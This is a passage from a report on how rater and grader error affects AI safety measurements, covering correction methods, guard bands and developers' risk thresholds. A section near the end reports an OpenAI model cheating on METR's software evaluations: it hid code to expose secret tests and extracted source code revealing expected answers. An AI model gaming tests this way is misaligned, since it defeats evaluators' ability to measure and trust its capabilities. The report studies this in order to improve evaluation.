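### Reusing error rates on another system

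That last condition is hard to meet when the evaluator moves to a different AI system, because raters also react to how a system writes. In the earlier example, raters caught half of agent A's confident false claims and 90% of agent B's more tentative ones. If the evaluator corrects both agents' rates using the raters' error rates on B, the result is correct for B, at 20%, but too low for A, at about 16% instead of 30%. A still looks safer than B, and the corrected figures look more trustworthy than the raw ones.

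Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even larger reversal with real data. Two model graders judged whether answers from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were correct. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores from one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with one calibration set for both models made the error much worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49).

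The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect scoring, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by this value, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the two models.

Using a separate calibration set for each model removed the false confidence but didn't produce a usable answer. The Rogan-Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

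Fiedler recommends estimating the sum separately for each system and checking whether the two values differ before sharing a calibration set. This check can miss a problem. On the mathematics questions, the two models' values were not clearly different and their true accuracy was almost equal, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that sharing is safe, especially when the systems are close. These results come from small models and from graders marking academic questions, so they don't show how much human raters' error rates differ between systems. It is safer to have experts score a new sample from every system the evaluator wants to compare.

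### Model graders as substitutes and second raters

A model grader can replace briefly trained people or work alongside them. It costs little to run on thousands of transcripts, and fatigue doesn't affect its scores. In the empathy study, a language model agreed with experts far more closely than crowdworkers did. The evaluator still needs expert scores to find the grader's error rates, so the useful comparison is between calibrating a grader and reporting the rate the experts found.

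Lee and colleagues calculated when the grader helps, assuming that it can score unlimited transcripts and that the evaluator uses the Rogan-Gladen correction. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the grader to help at any true rate. If both are 90%, it helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and if both are 95%, the range widens to between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven graders they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test. Individual preferences are partly a matter of taste, so a grader may do better when applying a rule with a clear answer.

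PPI++ is less demanding, but it still requires expert scores. For a behaviour with a true rate of 5%, a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity would make 200 expert scores about as informative as 360.

Graders can also consistently miss certain kinds of defect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Many involved several turns, such as a wrong item in the basket or an order placed without clear confirmation. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't correct a measured rate of zero, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the true rate is.

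The paper's data suggest that the grader noticed many of the problems, although the title implies that it missed most of them. The grader wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125 conversations from a set of 220. Of these notes, 114 concerned confirmation or the basket, and the grader filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its rubric had no category for such faults. The pass/fail check also left out the rubric scores and covered only crashes and a few fixed rules. Much of the failure therefore came from the rubric and the software around the grader, and human raters with the same form might have filed the faults in the same wrong category.

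People missed defects too. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations. One flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, including 8 that both flagged. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect. All of these results come from a small study of one company's product, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

These results support using a grader as a second rater, with an expert to settle disagreements. Suppose a person and a grader both have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among 1,000 transcripts with 50 false claims, they will disagree on about 187. If an expert scores those correctly, the measured rate falls to about 5.75%, which is closer to the true 5% than the rate from a majority vote of three raters.

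The expert never reads the transcripts that the person and the grader both score wrongly, so shared mistakes go uncorrected. If half of each one's mistakes are shared, the measured rate is about 9.4%. Such overlap is plausible, since Cheng and colleagues suspected that models and crowd workers shared some mistakes. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether people and graders overlook the same defects, and the overlap will differ between behaviours.

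An evaluator can measure how often the person and the grader make the same error by having the expert check a random sample of the transcripts on which they agree. If the expert checks 100 transcripts that both marked as clean and finds false claims in three, both missed a false claim in about 3% of that group, though with so small a sample the true figure could easily be 1% or 8%. The person also has to score each transcript before seeing the grader's answer, because raters tend to adopt suggested labels, and two scores that agree for that reason provide little more evidence than one.

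## How much error a safety measurement can bear

Training, voting and correction all leave some error in a measured rate, and whether that error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a chatbot is allowed to give dangerous advice in at most 5% of conversations. If its measured rate is 0.5%, an error of two percentage points can't change the decision. If its measured rate is 4%, the same error could lead a developer to release a chatbot that exceeds the limit.

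### A limit of 5% and a result of 3%

Suppose an evaluator will clear an AI agent for release only if the agent makes false claims in fewer than 5% of its transcripts. Non-expert raters score a random sample of 500 transcripts and find false claims in 15, so the measured rate is 3%.

Sampling error gives this rate a 95% margin of 1.5 points. The raters also make mistakes. Suppose the evaluator has used a calibration set to correct their known bias, and that the correction leaves a 95% margin of 2 points. If the two errors are independent, they will seldom both be large and in the same direction, so the evaluator combines them by adding their squares:

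√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points.

The true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.5%, so the evaluator doesn't clear the agent. But if the combined error is normally distributed and the evaluator knows nothing else about the agent, there is only about a 6% chance that its true rate exceeds 5%.

Reading more transcripts would barely help. Even with an unlimited number, the rater error of 2 points would put the upper end of the range at 5%, exactly on the limit. Reducing the rater error to 1 point would help more, because the combined margin would then be 1.8 points and the upper end 4.8%, which is low enough to clear the agent.

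The evaluator can also run this calculation backwards to find the error tolerance for the raters:

largest tolerable rater error = √(distance to the limit² − sampling error²).

| Measured rate | Distance to the 5% limit | Tolerable rater error, 500 transcripts | Tolerable rater error, 5,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 points | 3.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 2% | 3 points | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |
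| 3% | 2 points | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 4% | 1 point | None, as sampling error alone is 1.7 points | 0.8 points |

These are 95% margins, and they are rough at a measured rate of 1%, where 500 transcripts contain only five false claims. The evaluator must set the tolerance before knowing the measured rate, so they need an estimate from a pilot or an earlier version of the agent. If they expect a rate of about 3% and can have 500 transcripts scored, they need raters whose error stays within 1.3 points. The 5-point tolerance in the earlier example would be useless here because it is as large as the limit.

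Adding the squares is appropriate only after the evaluator has dealt with bias. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to checking products against limits, assumes that the user has already corrected every significant systematic error they know of. Without that correction, a measured rate of 3% can correspond to very different true rates. If the raters have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the true rate is about 1.3%. If they raise no false alarms but miss half of the false claims, it is 6%. An evaluator who can't tell which kind of raters they have shouldn't assume that the errors partly cancel. Adding the two margins directly instead gives 3.5 points and an upper end of 6.5%.

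### Guard bands

Laboratories face the same problem when they test products against a legal or technical limit. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, recommends considering a guard band. A guard band is the gap between the limit for the true value and a stricter limit for the measured value. In the worked example, it is 2.5 percentage points wide, so the evaluator clears an agent only if its measured rate is below 2.5%.

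Without a guard band, the evaluator would clear any agent that measured below 5%, including this one. ILAC calls this simple acceptance and warns that when a result is exactly on the limit, the true value can have a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. A laboratory can also report results near the limit as conditional passes or conditional fails. With a band of 2.5 points on each side of the limit, a measured rate below 2.5% is a pass, one between 2.5% and 5% is a conditional pass, one between 5% and 7.5% is a conditional fail, and one above 7.5% is a fail. An AI developer could respond to a conditional pass by releasing the agent to a small group of users while experts score more transcripts.

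The same 3% result passes with a band of 1 point and fails with a band of 2.5, so ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before the measurement. This is especially important if a developer tests its own system, because it could otherwise choose the band after seeing the result. ILAC leaves the choice of rule to the customer, who therefore takes on the risk of a wrong decision. This works poorly for AI, because much of the risk falls on users and the public, who usually have no say in the rule.

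The guard band belongs on the other side of the limit when an authority has to prove that someone broke a rule. Police issuing a speeding ticket, for example, allow for radar error in the driver's favour. To fine a developer for exceeding the 5% limit, a regulator working with the same errors would need a measured rate above 7.5%. Between 2.5% and 7.5%, the evidence would be too weak either to clear the agent or to punish its developer.

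A guard band based on each evaluator's own error rewards good measurement, because more accurate raters move the acceptance limit closer to 5%. But two developers can then face different acceptance limits because they hired different raters. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by using one band for every laboratory, based on the largest uncertainty it permits. AI evaluators could do the same, but each would first have to show that its raters' error was below the permitted maximum.

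Regulators can also limit the measurement error directly. In ILAC's example, a test of a meter for liquids other than water must have an uncertainty of less than a fifth of the error permitted in the meter. If an evaluator applied that fraction to the 5% limit, the combined margin would have to be below 1 percentage point. At a measured rate of 3%, that would require more than 1,100 transcripts even with perfect raters. The comparison is loose because a fraction that suits liquid meters has no connection to the harm an AI agent might do.

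### What each wrong decision costs

The right width for a guard band depends on how much harm each kind of wrong decision does. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) describes acceptance limits as a balance between accepting bad items, which harms the consumer, and rejecting good ones, which harms the producer. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar balance for AI. A test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a dangerous release. An overly strict test can deny people a useful system, and may also lead developers to distrust the test when a real danger appears.

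Suppose a missed danger costs M and a false alarm costs F, and q is the chance that the true rate is over the limit. Releasing the agent has the lower expected cost if q × M is less than (1 − q) × F, which means that

q < F / (F + M).

In the worked example, q is about 6%, so the evaluator should clear the agent only if a missed danger is less than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows how the acceptance limit changes with this ratio if the combined margin stays at 2.5 points.

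| Cost of a missed danger compared with a false alarm | Highest acceptable chance of being over the limit | Guard band | Highest measured rate that clears the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | None | 5.0% |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.6 points | 3.4% |
| 19 times | 5% | 2.1 points | 2.9% |
| 39 times | 2.5% | 2.5 points | 2.5% |
| 99 times | 1% | 3.0 points | 2.0% |

An evaluator who routinely uses a two-sided 95% interval is therefore acting as if a missed danger were 39 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be too strict for an agent that exaggerates how thoroughly it has checked a spelling list, and too lenient for a chatbot that encourages suicide. The calculation is crude, because it treats true rates of 5.1% and 20% as equally bad, and nobody can measure these harms exactly. It is still useful for checking whether a guard band fits the evaluator's view of the stakes.

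False alarms by the raters matter even if the evaluator cares mainly about missed dangers. If the raters' specificity is 95%, an agent that never makes a false claim will have a measured false-claim rate of about 5%. Without a correction, such an agent could rarely pass, and a developer would gain little by making its agent safer.

The evaluator can also postpone the decision and measure again. In an example protocol from 2024 for testing dangerous capabilities, METR argued that a developer whose model reaches a threshold of concern should often pause and build a better test instead of paying for expensive protections that may be unnecessary. This makes sense when waiting has few drawbacks and the agent isn't yet in use. If people already rely on the agent, a delay may prolong any harm it causes.

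### Safety buffers in AI development

AI developers already use limits of this kind, mostly for capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developers' policies and reports that most define capability thresholds, at which a model would pose severe risks and need stronger protections. Developers compare their test results with these thresholds.

Some developers also act before a model reaches the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes safety buffers measured in months or in effective compute, a measure of training effort. The developer chooses a test result that indicates the model is still one buffer away from the threshold. This gives the developer time to prepare protections before the model becomes dangerous, even though nobody can test a model constantly.

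A safety buffer allows for progress between tests but not for error in the test itself, which is what a guard band covers. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60%, and the developer acts at 50% because it expects a gain of at most 10 points before the next test. If raters score the model 4 points too low, a measured score of 49% is really 53%, and the model could reach 63% before the next test. To cover both the growth and the scoring error, the developer would have to act at 46%.

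In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for wide margins of safety because risk estimates are uncertain and current safeguards are unreliable. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest setting a threshold as low as halfway to the level of a human expert. But they don't want thresholds so low that any detectable increase in risk counts as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason to avoid sensitive tests.

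They also describe two ways to compare a result with a threshold. A developer can check whether the average result is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is, which amounts to having a guard band. The agent in the worked example passes the first check but fails the second.

If the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample. METR's protocol similarly recommended repeating the tasks until the whole 95% interval is below the threshold, or else treating the model as if it were above the threshold. The developer also has to correct for stopping early, since repeated checks make a favourable result more likely to occur by chance.

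This advice addresses sampling error but not rater error. If the raters miss half of the false claims and raise no false alarms, and the measured rate stays at 3%, a larger sample only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong decision.

Gekker and colleagues add that experts examining the results should agree on whether a capability exceeds its threshold, and that any dispute about what the threshold means should be settled when the test is designed. In their example, the threshold is a 10% rate of writing code that can spread through a network and cause damage. If a system succeeds in 3 of 50 attempts, its measured rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 16%. Two experts could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system is below the threshold, unless they had also agreed how to treat the uncertainty.

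Agreement on the decision is a sensible target because it ignores differences that don't matter. If the limit is 10%, evaluators who measure 1% and 3% will both clear the system, but the same two-point gap leads to opposite decisions when they measure 9% and 11%. No level of accuracy can guarantee agreement close to the limit. If the true rate is exactly at the limit and errors are equally likely in either direction, each evaluator has a 50% chance of clearing the system, so two independent evaluators will reach the same decision only half the time.

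### How precisely developers state their limits

An evaluator can calculate a tolerance for error only if someone has stated a limit, and published safety frameworks seldom give a usable number. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would tolerate, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

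No framework defined its risk tolerance by combining the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't state what probability of such a harm would be unacceptable. xAI also gave figures for misuse, which were more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. These figures describe outcomes to prevent, so an evaluator can't compare them directly with the share of transcripts in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

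The limits for safeguards are closer to what raters measure. Stelling and colleagues looked for requirements such as that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's safety training succeed, and found none in any framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) likewise reported that Anthropic's safeguards for deploying models at its third safety level had no numerical thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the findings about Anthropic may be out of date.

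Both assessments cover what developers have published, and a company may use stricter numbers internally. But outsiders can't check those, and the law increasingly refers to the published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. If the framework promises only to prevent "meaningful uplift", a regulator will struggle to prove a violation even if the raters are accurate.

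A developer could reasonably object that exact limits for rare catastrophes would give a false impression of precision, because nobody has enough data to estimate their probability. Raman and colleagues themselves warn that relying only on probabilistic methods would favour the dangers to which people can attach meaningful numbers. The objection is much weaker for behaviours that raters can count, such as how often a chatbot fails to give a suicidal user a crisis contact. A developer can set a limit for that rate even if it can't calculate how many deaths the limit will prevent.

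### When the scoring rule decides the result

Sometimes the largest uncertainty comes from how the evaluator decides to count a behaviour. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

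METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

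| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a developer had set a limit of 100 hours. It would approve the model under METR's usual rule but reject it if cheating counted as success. If it left out the cheating attempts, it couldn't decide, because the interval extends far above and below the limit.

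No amount of rater training would remove these differences. Training might help people recognise cheating, which could raise the estimate if it passed as success. But even if raters identified every attempt correctly, someone would still have to choose how to score the attempts, and each option has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test instead of doing the intended work.

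The best rule for scoring cheating depends partly on the decision the score will inform. A company that wants an agent to write reliable software has good reason to count cheating as failure. A security team worried about what the same agent could do on its network may care that it can find and exploit faults, even if the task was meant to measure something else. An evaluator should choose the main rule beforehand and also report the result under the other reasonable rules, so that readers can see whether the choice would change their decision.

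METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A poor measurement can be tolerable if other evidence places a model well below a threshold. Here, though, the other benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions.

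Measured rates can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the rubric doesn't settle whether a vague statement such as "I've gone through the proofs" is a false claim, the rate can change by several percentage points without any rater making a mistake.

### Conventional cut-offs for agreement

Researchers often judge ratings against a fixed level of agreement rather than the amount of error acceptable for the decision at hand. They commonly rely on ratings with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.800 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800. These cut-offs are the same whether the ratings will be used in a study of newspaper headlines or in a decision to release an AI system.

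Two invented agents show why this can mislead. Experts and raters score 1,000 transcripts from each, and the limit is again 5%.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| False claims found by experts | 60 (6%) | 10 (1%) |
| False claims found by raters | 45, all correct (4.5%) | 10, of which 6 are correct (1%) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Decision without a guard band | Cleared wrongly | Cleared correctly |

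The ratings of agent X pass the stricter cut-off, but the raters missed a quarter of the false claims, enough for an unsafe agent to score below the limit. The ratings of agent Y fail even the lower cut-off, but the four misses and four false alarms cancel out, and the agent is so far below the limit that a much larger error would not have changed the decision. The 90% agreement rule in *BeaverTails* has a similar weakness to these cut-offs.

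A low alpha is still a useful warning. The raters of agent Y can't reliably identify which transcripts contain false claims, so an evaluator shouldn't use their scores to choose transcripts to investigate. Their mistakes also might not cancel out when they score the next agent. An evaluator can treat a low alpha as a reason to examine the rubric, the raters and the number of positive cases, and decide separately whether the measured rate is accurate enough.

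A strict cut-off can also rule out experts' ratings. The clinicians who validated VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, had an alpha of 0.77, which is one of the better results for safety judgements but supports only tentative conclusions under the usual convention. An evaluator who rejected their ratings would have no obvious source of better ones, but the clinicians disagreed enough that their ratings are not suitable for every purpose.

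### Lessons from medical tests

American rules for medical tests come closer to basing the allowable error on how a test will be used. A waiver under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) lets people without laboratory training run certain simple tests. The manufacturer sets the allowable error in advance, then checks whether untrained users stay within it.

An evaluator could follow the same order. They would first derive the tolerance from the decision, then write the instructions and rubric, and then recruit people similar to the intended raters. These people would score transcripts alone, without coaching, and the evaluator would use an equivalence test to check whether the rate they measured was close enough to the experts'. Testing the whole procedure would be more informative than testing whether the raters had understood their training, because it would also reveal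 mistakes caused by fatigue, confusing software or unanswered questions.

The comparison with medicine has limits. In a simple medical test, the device does most of the measuring and the user mainly follows the steps and reads the result, whereas a person who scores a transcript has to make the judgement themselves. Many medical tests can also be checked against a trusted laboratory method, but experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was harmful.

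A medical test usually informs a decision about one patient, so a false result for one person isn't offset by the opposite mistake for another. When scores are used only to calculate a rate, mistakes that cancel out are tolerable.

The hardest difference to overcome is that AI systems change. Unlike glucose in a blood sample, an agent's false claims may become harder to detect after an update, because the new version may word them more persuasively. The evaluator would therefore have to repeat at least part of the test with transcripts from the new version.
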